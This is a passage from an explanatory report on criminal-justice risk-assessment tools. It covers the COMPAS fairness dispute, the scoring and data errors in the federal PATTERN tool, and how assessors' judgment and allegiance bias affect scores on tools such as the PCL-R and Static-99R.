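Which standard should take priority depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone above the cut-off the longest penalty and everyone else the shortest. If the penalties differed by 30 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average over six days more than white defendants. If a high score led to a place in a treatment program instead, getting high scores more often might count as an advantage.

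The base rates are also open to dispute because they count arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference reflects policing. A tool could then have equal predictive values across groups for arrests but not for crimes.

### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Three years later, a Federal Trade Commission economist working on his own time found that ProPublica had included 998 too many reoffenders in its data (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). He plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped these later defendants if they had no new arrest, but had mistakenly kept them if they did.

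Without them, the share of people who reoffended falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, since they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding about race still holds. The predictive values drop to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, so the mistake had made COMPAS look better than it was. The gap between these values widens from four points to six, which weakens Northpointe's defense a little.

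Because ProPublica had put its data online, Barenstein could plot the dates and find the mistake. But publication alone wasn't enough, since many researchers had already used the same files, apparently without noticing it.

### How COMPAS compares with simple formulas

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions. The formula was as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also paid 400 people online to predict whether real Broward defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile records, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. Participants were correct 62% of the time, and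 COMPAS 65%. About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

The company, by then called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It thought the researchers had probably built and tested the two-input formula on the same data, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. This is a fair concern in general, but a formula with two inputs has little room to fit the quirks of thousands of cases. The company also argued that the result was good news because it confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. COMPAS may predict well, but that doesn't justify keeping its formula secret. If two public facts predict equally well, defendants are giving up the right to see the formula without getting more accurate predictions in return.

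Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got much the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a logistic regression on the same five facts 68%. When participants had to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, and got no feedback, their accuracy fell to 60%. COMPAS and the regression both reached 89%, but that is no better than predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime.

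Lin and colleagues then turned to the LSI-R, the questionnaire in the Indiana and Kansas cases, and added ten facts about subjects such as work, education and drinking. The participants hardly improved, but the regression got better at ranking people. In one state's data, 80% of those who later went back to prison were in the half that the regression ranked as riskiest, against 74% for the LSI-R and 58% for the participants. So extra information can help, but the best rankings here came from an ordinary regression, which anyone could print on a page.

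Other researchers have taken the reverse approach, using machine learning to search for the best formula that a person can still read. One such rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that even the most powerful machine learning models do not seem to predict any better than very simple rules. They don't recommend using this rule in court. Anyone can see that it treats 19-year-old men and women differently, and can object.

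The broadest comparison is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They used records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over both six months and two years, giving 12 prediction problems. Models too complex to follow did not predict significantly better than readable ones on any of the 12. Several readable models also predicted better than both COMPAS and the PSA.

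This last result calls for some caution. The new models had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested them on data from the same place, and a model moved from one state to the other usually did worse. The study also counted only offenses that led to a conviction, whereas the PSA predicts arrests. A county that built its own formula might therefore do better than one that bought or borrowed a national tool, but the advantage would come more from local data than from secrecy.

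### Reconstructing COMPAS from the outside

Rudin, Wang and Coker also tried to work out how COMPAS calculates a score. They started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work problems, and history of breaking supervision rules. The guide does not give the weights, but it shows that the two age terms lower the score and the other three raise it.

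The researchers had the raw scores, before COMPAS converts them to a scale of 1 to 10. They reasoned that at each age the data should include someone with no earlier record and no other risk factors, who should have the lowest possible raw score for that age. If so, the lowest score at each age shows how much age alone contributes, and if COMPAS followed the equation in the guide, those scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

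The scores fall along a curve as age rises. Each extra year seems to subtract 0.056 points from the general score up to about age 33, 0.032 points from there to 50, and 0.021 points after that. The yearly drop in the violence score shrinks much more sharply, from 0.205 points before age 22 to 0.025 after 48. If these estimates are right, an extra year of age lowers the violence score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The New York plaintiffs sued partly to find out how much youth counts, and these figures give a rough estimate.

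Next, the researchers subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from the person's criminal record, with and without race as an extra input. Adding race made very little difference. In their best model for the general score, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 points to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal record.

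This contradicts another of ProPublica's findings. The journalists found in a regression that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, record and later offending. Rudin and colleagues object that this regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, though ProPublica's published results show that it sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). These bands are still so wide that a 26-year-old counts the same as a 44-year-old. If black defendants were younger within each band, an effect of age could have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

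The reconstruction also has weak points. The researchers had none of the answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use, and nobody outside the company can check their estimates. They were surprised to find that the general score depended only weakly on criminal record, although Northpointe had told Loomis in its guide that the scores rest largely on it. Several people with long records had the lowest possible score, among them a man whose history included cocaine trafficking and the aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. The researchers suspected data-entry errors but had no way to check.

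### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin and colleagues quote them as saying that the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that the guide was no place to discuss how COMPAS transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied that the informal description was an equation. They took Northpointe's answer as a sign that they were right about the curve, which seems reasonable, since Northpointe did not say that age has a straight-line effect.

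In one useful correction, the company's Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, they began to see a clearer link between criminal record and score. Their surprising result was therefore at least partly an error that one line of documentation would have prevented.

Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. Researchers and journalists often write that it uses 137. Equivant says that the risk score has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 help identify what help a person needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violence score alone. These figures may all be correct if Equivant counts a group of questions, such as those on education and work, as one input. The number of questions matters more to a defendant, because a wrong answer to any of the 26 could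 change his score.

Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that "every agency using these instruments already has full access" to the scoring process. If that is true, Wisconsin's corrections department could have looked up how COMPAS worked while the state's highest court was asking lawyers about it and getting few answers. An agency's access doesn't help the person being scored unless the agency shares the information. Rudin and colleagues mention that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. The company was still fighting in New York a year later to keep the model from Rudin.

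### What secrecy buys, and where this evidence stops

COMPAS did not predict better than a simple formula in any of these comparisons. The comparisons rely heavily on data from one Florida county, and nobody knows what jailed people would have done if a judge had released them. But equivant's own response did not argue that COMPAS was more accurate than the two-input formula. When a tool works from a few recorded facts, a secret formula seems to predict little or no better than a published one.

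Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that they would not invest in developing a tool if competitors could copy it. Rudin and colleagues accept that intellectual property normally works this way, but see no need for it here because academics are willing to build such formulas for free. The PSA supports their view, since a foundation paid for it and publishes the points table.

Simple formulas may not do as well with richer material. A rule based on age and prior convictions predicts well partly because the data contain little else of use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that machine learning gains most from text, audio and video, because the patterns there are more complicated. In a police report, "he had a knife" means one thing about a suspect and another about a victim, and a formula that gave each word a fixed number of points could not distinguish them. A model that reads the whole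 report might predict better than any formula that fits on a page. But the gain would come from the model's complexity, and a company could publish every number in the model without making it any easier to follow.

Good validation results also don't make a tool accountable. An AUC is calculated across thousands of people, so one defendant's score can be badly wrong without noticeably changing it. It doesn't help a judge combine the score with other facts about the case, either. Suppose a judge learns that a defendant has just finished drug treatment. COMPAS includes questions about drug use, but the judge can't see how many points the answers added to the score, so can't tell how much to subtract. A judge using the PSA can see from its points table that drug use isn't part of the score.

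## Does publishing a formula keep the scores correct?

The federal prison system scores its prisoners with a formula whose points anyone can look up. Congress ordered the tool in the First Step Act of December 2018, and the Justice Department named it PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The Act also requires the Attorney General to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results. Defendants scored by COMPAS had neither public weights nor this kind of review, so PATTERN is a good test of how well publication and review together keep scores correct.

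### What a low score earns

Prisoners without a disqualifying offense can earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days in which they successfully take part in approved programs. Those at minimum or low risk, whose risk does not rise over two assessments in a row, earn another five days, so 360 days of participation earns them 180 days of credit instead of 120. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) describes these rules. The agency's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a harsher version, in which people above low risk receive no credits, but in both versions the cut-off between low and medium risk matters most.

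The score soon had a second use. During the pandemic, the Bureau of Prisons used it as one factor in deciding whom to send home early. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) calls this use unexpected.

### How the points add up

PATTERN consists of four formulas. Men and women each have one scale for general reoffending (a new arrest, excluding minor traffic offenses, or a return to federal prison within three years) and one for arrests for violence. A prisoner's category is the higher of the two results. The developers used records of about 223,000 people released between 2009 and 2015, and converted regression coefficients into whole points. For example, the coefficient for men's age was 0.07, so the points rise in steps of seven across six age bands, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men of 25 or younger.

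The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), which introduced version 1.2 of the tool, works through several hypothetical cases. In one, a 25-year-old man enters prison with a five-year sentence for drug trafficking, two earlier convictions, a drug problem and no diploma. He gets 35 points for age, 16 for criminal history and 6 for past violence, for a high-risk total of 57. By his release at age 30, he has completed residential drug treatment, three other programs and one work program, and has had two minor infractions, both early in his sentence. His score is now 32, two points above the low-risk maximum of 30.

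### Mistakes in the printed table

The Act gave the developers only 210 days, and a government shutdown used up some of them. The first report, in July 2019, contained at least nine mistakes, which the Department of Justice corrected in its January 2020 update. For example, the first report had switched men's points for serious infractions with their points for all infractions. But the update introduced new mistakes, and the Bureau of Prisons began scoring everyone in its custody that month.

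In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the annual review. They received the developers' data and code. The institute published their findings in January 2021 in the *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*.

The January 2020 table had wrong point values in three rows. The points for time since the last serious infraction should have run 0, 1, 2, 3 on the men's violence scale and 0, 2, 4, 6 on the women's general scale, but the table had them the other way round. On the women's violence scale, criminal history should have added at most 10 points, but the table gave up to 20. A separate official report put the top of the men's minimum-risk category at 10 points, but the developers had used 8.

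Staff used these numbers to score real prisoners. On the violence scale, a woman in the category for the longest criminal records got 20 points for her record, and medium risk starts at a total of 20.

A careful reader might have suspected a misprint, because two neighboring columns look swapped and the women's violence points for criminal history are identical to the men's. But the wrong values are possible ones, and the department's own examples would have reassured anyone who checked. In one example, a woman convicted of fraud breaks serious rules three times in prison and scores 29 points, which is low risk. That calculation uses the misprinted value. With the correct value she scores 32, which is medium risk under the cut-offs that the consultants later printed.

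Other errors were easier to catch. The department wrote that men who finished more than ten programs would lose twelve points, but the table directly above gives eight. In one example, a man gets six points for infractions, although that input allows at most three. Neither error affected anyone's score, because staff used the points table.

Simple addition is another way to check the scores. The highest possible points in each column should add up to the top of the high-risk range, and in the consultants' corrected table they do for three of the four columns. The women's violence column adds up to 43, but the range printed two pages later stops at 33. The published documents don't settle which figure is wrong. A typing error in the 33 would harm nobody, because every score from 26 up is high risk anyway, but a point value that is still wrong could matter.

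### Mistakes that needed the data and the code

The developers made the more serious errors when preparing the inputs, before they estimated the weights. Readers cannot detect these errors from the table.

The clearest case is age, which the form records at assessment but the developers had measured at release. The man in the drug case would be 30 in their data and 25 on his first score sheet, a difference worth 14 points. The developers had also measured eleven other inputs up to the release date, including infractions, programs and drug treatment, but staff can only score what has happened by the day of the assessment.

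The programs input was supposed to count completed courses, but the code counted courses people had joined. The work input was supposed to count a job in the federal prison industries as one program, however long it lasted. The code counted each day as a separate program, so two days of work put someone in the top category, "two or more". People who had completed both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind, which earns less. The developers had also reported excluding people who died within three years of release, but those people were still in the data, where most would look like successes because they could not be arrested after they died.

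| Error | Could a reader of the published documents find it? |
|---|---|
| Text and table disagree about credit for programs | Yes, by comparing them |
| Points for time since last serious infraction swapped between two scales | Could suspect it, but not confirm it |
| Women's criminal history points doubled on the violence scale | Could suspect it, but not confirm it |
| Men's minimum-risk cut-off too high | No |
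| Age measured at release | No |
| Infraction-free time measured at release | Partly: a footnote defines it that way |
| Joining a program counted as completing it | No |
| Each day of prison-industry work counted as a program | No |
| Residential drug treatment not fully credited | No |

A wrong input can also distort the weights of the correct inputs, because a regression estimates all the weights together. If the data don't show that some people finished a course, the regression may attribute part of their success to another trait they share, such as being older. When the consultants corrected the inputs and reran the regressions, 37 of the 60 weights (15 inputs on each of four scales) changed.

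The usual accuracy figures did not show that anything was wrong with version 1.2. Its AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79, and those of the later corrected version were 0.75 to 0.79. Moving points between inputs that tend to go together changes the ranking of relatively few pairs of people, so it barely affects the AUC.

### How many people had the wrong category?

Hester and Labrecque compared the tool in use with a provisional corrected version for everyone in federal custody on November 28, 2020. About 10.9% of the men and 9.8% of the women changed category.

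| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In custody | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| Changed category | 13,410 | 760 |
| Moved from low to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |
| Moved from medium to low | 2,793 | 100 |
| **Crossed the low-medium line** | **5,130** | **348** |

The errors put 2,893 people at medium risk who would have been low-risk under the corrected weights, and favored another 2,585. The National Institute of Justice argued that the errors had not reduced anyone's credits, because the pandemic had stopped most of the programs that earn them. That may be right, but the agency acknowledged that the Bureau had also used the scores to help choose people for home confinement. It did not estimate how many people the errors had kept in prison by affecting those choices.

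In January 2022, WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*, a story by the national broadcaster NPR, gave a larger figure, reporting that "about 14,000" people had been put in the wrong categories. This appears to be the November 2020 count, since the 13,410 men and 760 women in that count add up to 14,170. Fewer than four in ten of these people had crossed the cutoff that affects credits.

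According to the first release of the January 2021 review, the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised release reduced this to the 1,745 people whose category changed when the Bureau fixed only the misprints. The stated reason was that the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. Requiring approval is defensible, since few people would want consultants to rewrite a formula that affects prison time without it. But as a result, the government kept using weights it knew came from faulty data until April 2022, more than two years after scoring began.

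### The scores that staff wrote down

Until August 2021, staff filled in PATTERN by hand. The Bureau's researchers wrote a program to calculate the scores from prison records, then compared its results with what staff had recorded. The two risk levels differed for more than 20% of people in custody, and the consultants got the same result when they repeated the check.

This problem is much larger than the wrong weights, affecting more than 26,000 people in a population of about 130,000. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote that errors had misclassified "tens of thousands" of prisoners, in a statement included in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022). The hand-scoring comparison supports that number, but the NPR story the ACLU cited does not.

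The researchers could not easily tell what had gone wrong, because staff had entered only the final category into the computer, without the total or the answers. They had to ask regional offices for paper forms. Most mismatches came from complicated inputs such as infractions and programs, but some came from simple ones, such as whether a person had a sex offense conviction.

The public table is most useful for catching errors like these. A prisoner who knows his own record can add up his points and challenge a wrong total. NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, publishes score sheets that make this easier. But the check works only if the table is right. A woman who added up her violence score in 2020 using the misprinted points would have reached the same inflated total as the staff member who used them, and would have missed the error.

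The Bureau has since automated the scoring. Its technology office and its researchers each wrote a program in a different language, then adjusted the programs until their results matched. This is a good way to catch coding mistakes, but it doesn't catch errors in a prisoner's file, because both programs will produce the same wrong score from the same wrong entry.

### The corrected version, and race

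The rebuilt formula, version 1.3, appeared in December 2021 and took effect the following spring. The man in the drug case still gets 32 points, because drug treatment now takes off four points instead of six and his three programs take off six instead of four. But the consultants also recalculated the cut-offs to keep each category about the same size, which made 32 the highest low-risk score for men. In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the low-risk limit to 39 for men and from 34 to 38 for women, as a matter of policy rather than to correct an error.

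Race was one reason for raising it. In January 2020 the Department of Justice had called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. But groups with equal AUCs can have very different false-alarm rates, as the Broward County data showed for COMPAS. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers people released in fiscal year 2019. Among those with no new arrest, 41% of the black men and 19% of the white men had scored above the low-medium line on the general scale.

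Some gap of this kind is unavoidable when arrest rates differ, but the consultants also found that the same score corresponded to different risks in different groups. Black men were less likely to be arrested again than white men with the same general score. The difference was 2% among people released in 2016, 3% in 2017 and more than 6% in 2019. On the violence scale, black men were nearly 5% more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score. The general scale underestimated the risk for Native American men by about 12.5%.

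The consultants found similar patterns when they tested version 1.2, so correcting the data and weights neither caused this problem nor fixed it. Moving the cut-off made more black and Hispanic prisoners eligible for the extra credits but did not change the scores. Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union told NPR that no technical fix would make the tool fair and that the department should suspend it. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies such tools, thought PATTERN might be worth saving because the alternative is the gut instinct of "very flawed humans".

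### Does the public table deserve the credit?

Arguably, the system worked. Congress required an annual review, the reviewers found the errors within months of getting the files, and the department published an embarrassing list of them. The later reviews also include enough figures for a reader to recalculate the false positive rates by race. Publication had some effect even before the consultants arrived. After the July 2019 report, someone posted a working model of PATTERN online, and people complained that it seemed to give prisoners no way to reach a lower category. The department responded with its worked examples. The committee of outside experts that advises the department said the model had errors, but the official table also had errors.

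The Bureau's experience suggests that publishing a formula does not keep the scores correct. It used misprinted points for about a year and faulty weights for over two years, though both were public. The consultants found the deeper errors because they had the data and code, and because it was their job to look. Barenstein, however, was able to find the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data without being appointed to check it, because the files were online.

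The department has serious reasons for withholding PATTERN's data. The data include arrest records that states shared under agreements forbidding further disclosure, and researchers have to pass expensive background checks. But these reasons hardly apply to the code. A programmer who read the code for prison-industry work could probably have spotted that it counted each day as a program, without seeing any prisoner's file. Publishing the code along with the points would have given outsiders a chance to find several of the errors in the table above that they could not otherwise have found.

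When the 2023 review came out, the Bureau was still using a formula that differed from the one the consultants had tested. The tested version counts a prisoner on the waiting list for high school equivalency classes as not participating, but the Bureau counts that person as enrolled, which takes one point off a man's general score and three off a woman's. The consultants had pointed this out a year earlier.

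Everyone in the validation data up to that point had left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the consultants used a computer to calculate from the files what each person's score would have been. The AUCs therefore describe these calculated scores, not the ones staff gave by hand, more than a fifth of which ended in a different category. The first people to leave prison with real PATTERN scores were due to appear in the following year's review.

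## What happens when a human assessor's judgment supplies the inputs?

The Bureau of Prisons was able to discover that its staff had mis-scored PATTERN because nearly everything on the form also appears in prison files, so a computer could work out the right answer. Other tools include items that can't be scored from files, such as whether a person has a bad attitude or feels remorse. An assessor has to judge these, usually after an interview, and the formula adds up the assessor's opinions in the same way as it adds up convictions.

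A fixed formula limits the assessor's discretion. A probation officer who thinks a man is dangerous cannot count his two convictions as four, but can still rate his attitude as poor. Fixing the weights therefore moves discretion into the inputs that allow judgment, and someone who sees only the total score can't tell how much of it depends on that judgment.

### Facts and ratings on the same form

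| Tool | An input that staff can copy from a record | An input that someone has to rate |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Number of earlier arrests | Whether the person is "a suspected or admitted gang member", going by "the screener's observations" |
| LSI-R | Number of earlier convictions | "Unfavorable attitude toward convention" |
| PCL-R | Revocation of an earlier conditional release | Failure to accept responsibility for one's actions |

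The COMPAS questions come from Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). The gang question belongs to the criminal associates scale, and it is unclear whether that scale affects the risk scores. Northpointe names criminal associates as a primary factor in the general reoffending score but omits them from the list of components on the same page. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, thinks the risk scores probably exclude them. COMPAS reports can still show associates and "criminal thinking" as bars beside the risk scores, and Karp found judges and lawyers in Wisconsin reading such bars as predictions. Northpointe's guide for practitioners states that these scales are not meant to be predictive.

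In the LSI-R, the assessor's ratings go straight into the total. The tool's 54 items all have the same weight, but the ratings themselves can be hard to decide. Idaho's scoring guide has the assessor rate a person's attitude toward convention on a scale where 3 is best. A person who is "committed and invested in society's institutions" gets a 3. One who is "supportive of a relatively pro-social lifestyle" and has a few fairly strong ties to home, school or work gets a 2. Karp finds it hard to distinguish the two. She cites a 2003 study for Pennsylvania's parole board in which assessors agreed on this item 72% of the time, below the board's minimum of 80%. Not every disagreement changes the total, because an item adds at most one point and neighboring ratings can lead to the same result. When one does, a reader can't tell from the total whether the difference came from the assessor's judgment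 or a miscounted conviction.

Remorse is no easier to rate. Assessors who use Ohio's risk tool ask people questions such as how they think their victims feel, then give 0 to 2 points for an item called "Criminal Pride".

The PCL-R (Psychopathy Checklist-Revised) measures psychopathic personality traits. Experts often use it in American courts when a state wants to confine a sex offender beyond the end of his sentence. The expert scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, and in the United States a total of 30 out of 40 is classified as psychopathy, according to the encyclopedia entry *PCL R*. A parole file can show whether officials ever revoked a man's release, which is one of the items, but the item on whether he accepts responsibility depends on the expert's judgment.

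### Question 19

*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was arrested at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years into his sentence, he had taken college classes, trained service dogs for veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The board denied him parole in July 2016, and one of its main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

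New York's version of COMPAS counts behavior in prison twice, once through the official disciplinary record and once through the assessor's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The assessor had checked "yes" for Rodriguez. Other prisoners showed Rodriguez their reports, and he saw that some men with violent incidents in the past two years had received a "no".

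Rodriguez could not calculate how much this answer had affected his score because the weights were secret, so he compared his assessment with other men's. One man's answers matched his own on everything except question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This evidence is informal and reached Wexler through Rodriguez, but if nothing else changed in the second man's assessment, the assessor's opinion on that one question changed his score by seven points.

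It persuaded the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to Rodriguez in September that the answer should change before his next hearing. But nobody produced a new assessment, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he faced the board with the same high score, told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was, and won parole.

A published formula would have spared Rodriguez the detective work, but it would not have told him why the assessor checked "yes" or made anyone enter the correction that the prison had already accepted. New York's courts can sometimes help with mistakes of this kind. One prisoner objected that his COMPAS form referred to force and deviate behavior that his offenses did not support, and an appeals court ruled that the lower court should not have dismissed his petition, according to New York Appellate Digest's *References to Deviate Behavior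 and Use of Force in Petitioner-Inmate's Crime and* related documents. He could compare the entry with the crimes in his file, whereas it is harder to prove that someone's disciplinary issues are not "notable".

### Does it matter who hires the expert?

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether experts' ratings depend on who pays them. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99R. The Static-99R is used to predict whether sex offenders will reoffend, and it relies mostly on facts such as age and earlier offenses. In return for the training, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for pay.

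Some weeks later, 108 of them returned and met a real lawyer. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense. They all then scored the same offenders. The lawyer spent only 15 minutes with them, and just four people guessed that the job was fake, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

On the PCL-R, prosecution experts gave each of the three main offenders about three points more on average than defense experts did. The effect size d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) ranged up to 0.85 in the experiment. At 0.85, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 times in 100.

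A difference of three points out of 40 can matter because a court often hears one expert from each side. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29%. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

The Static-99R scores shifted less. The prosecution's experts gave scores more than two standard errors higher than the defense's experts did in 18 to 20% of comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). This is most likely because the Static-99R requires less interpretation. An expert scoring the PCL-R has to judge whether a man is "glib", but can check the file for the previous convictions that the Static-99R asks about.

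Even factual inputs leave some discretion. A Static-99R score means little until someone compares it with the reoffending rates of a reference group, and there is more than one group to choose from. A study by Chevalier and colleagues (2014) suggests that experts report and interpret the scores in ways that favor the side that usually hires them, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*.

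In real trials, the gap between prosecution and defense experts' PCL-R scores is about twice as large as in the experiment. Prosecution experts averaged around 24 points and defense experts around 18 for the same people, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Some of this gap probably comes from sorting, since lawyers can pick sympathetic experts and experts can pick their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would work only for the prosecution. Random assignment ruled out sorting in the experiment, so the three-point gap there came from the experts' belief that one side had hired them.

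Probation officers and prison counselors don't have a client in this sense, so COMPAS or LSI-R scores may not be off by a similar amount. But the experiment shows that trained people can read the same file and arrive at different totals without realizing why. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew that allegiance existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own.

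### How often do two assessors agree?

A figure like Pennsylvania's 72% is hard to interpret, because two assessors who guess will also agree some of the time. Researchers often prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the people being scored:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from raters and error)

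An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that scores differ only because the people being assessed differ, while an ICC of 0 means that the differences come entirely from raters and chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real differences between people have a variance of 36 and that raters and error add 24. The ICC is 36/60, or 0.60. If the errors follow a bell curve, two raters who score the same person will differ by about five and a half points on average.

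| Tool | Who scored the same people | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Trained raters in research studies | 0.86–0.94 |
| PCL-R | Evaluators in proceedings to confine sex offenders | 0.60 |
| PCL-R | Raters in Belgian prisons and hospitals | 0.42 |
| PCL-R | Opposing experts in such proceedings | 0.39 |
| Static-99 | Evaluators in proceedings to confine sex offenders | 0.78 |

The 0.60 and 0.78 come from *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, by Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, and the other figures come from Palo Alto University. The Miller study is the fairest comparison here because it compared the two tools in the same kind of proceeding. It found that the tool with more factual inputs was more reliable.

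An offender's PCL-R total depends partly on who the evaluator is, as well as on which side the evaluator works for. Among 558 offenders whom Texas evaluated for confinement, about 32% of the variance in totals came from differences between evaluators, some of whom tend to give higher scores than others.

### Do manuals, training and second raters fix it?

A scoring manual works well when it defines a fact. Arizona's has three pages on pending charges, which can settle most arguments about what "pending" means. Manuals work less well for rating attitudes, because they have to describe one impression in terms of others, as Idaho's does.

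Arizona also had an attitude item that two assessors would almost always score the same way, though few people would defend what it measures. Karp found a 1999 questionnaire there for a short screening tool with eight possible points. Anyone who agreed that "it is okay to have tattoos or bodypiercing" got a point for attitude. The scoresheet lists only whether the client has attitudes "non-conforming to societal norms", with no mention of tattoos, so a lawyer who read the published points would have missed the problem. In Virginia's version, assessors ask open questions and are told to listen for rationalizations, which makes more sense but restores their discretion.

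Training reduces disagreement between assessors but doesn't eliminate it. In the Texas study, differences between evaluators were smaller among the 11 who had attended a PCL-R workshop than among all 14. In Portland State University's *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, which covers the LSI-R's successor, four trained students rated nine recorded interviews and agreed adequately or better in most areas. They were less consistent and less accurate on procriminal attitudes and companions than on education and work.

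Closer agreement between assessors doesn't always mean better predictions. Palo Alto University describes a comparison in which licensed clinicians varied more in their PCL-R scores than graduate students did, yet predicted later violence better. The clinicians had interviewed the people they scored, while the students had only read files, so the clinicians' scores may have reflected useful information as well as error. Scoring rules strict enough to make everyone agree could lose that information.

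A second rater helps in a way that is easy to calculate. If k raters score a person independently, the reliability of their average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC for a single rater is 0.60, averaging two raters' scores raises reliability to 0.75, and averaging four raises it to 0.86, which just reaches the range found in research. But collecting and reviewing the information for one PCL-R can take up to three hours, so four raters could need twelve. COMPAS takes about an hour, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, and an agency that assesses every prisoner would have to pay for another hour per prisoner for each added rater. Averaging also cancels only the errors that raters don't share. Ten experts who all believe they work for the prosecution would still average about three points higher than ten who believe they work for the defense.

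Asking experts to reason more carefully has not removed the bias. The newest test is Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026). They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a child sexual abuse case and told each that the defense, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Half had to fill in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with each competing explanation. Who had supposedly hired them did not significantly change how credible participants found the allegation, but it did change which evidence they emphasized. The matrix made no significant difference. Participants judged credibility rather than scoring risk, and the sample was smaller than planned, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from the matrix.

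Hiding the client's identity from the expert is more promising, because only the experts' belief about their client differed in Murrie and colleagues' experiment. This is practical when the expert scores from a file, but it does not correct habits that the expert brings to every case.

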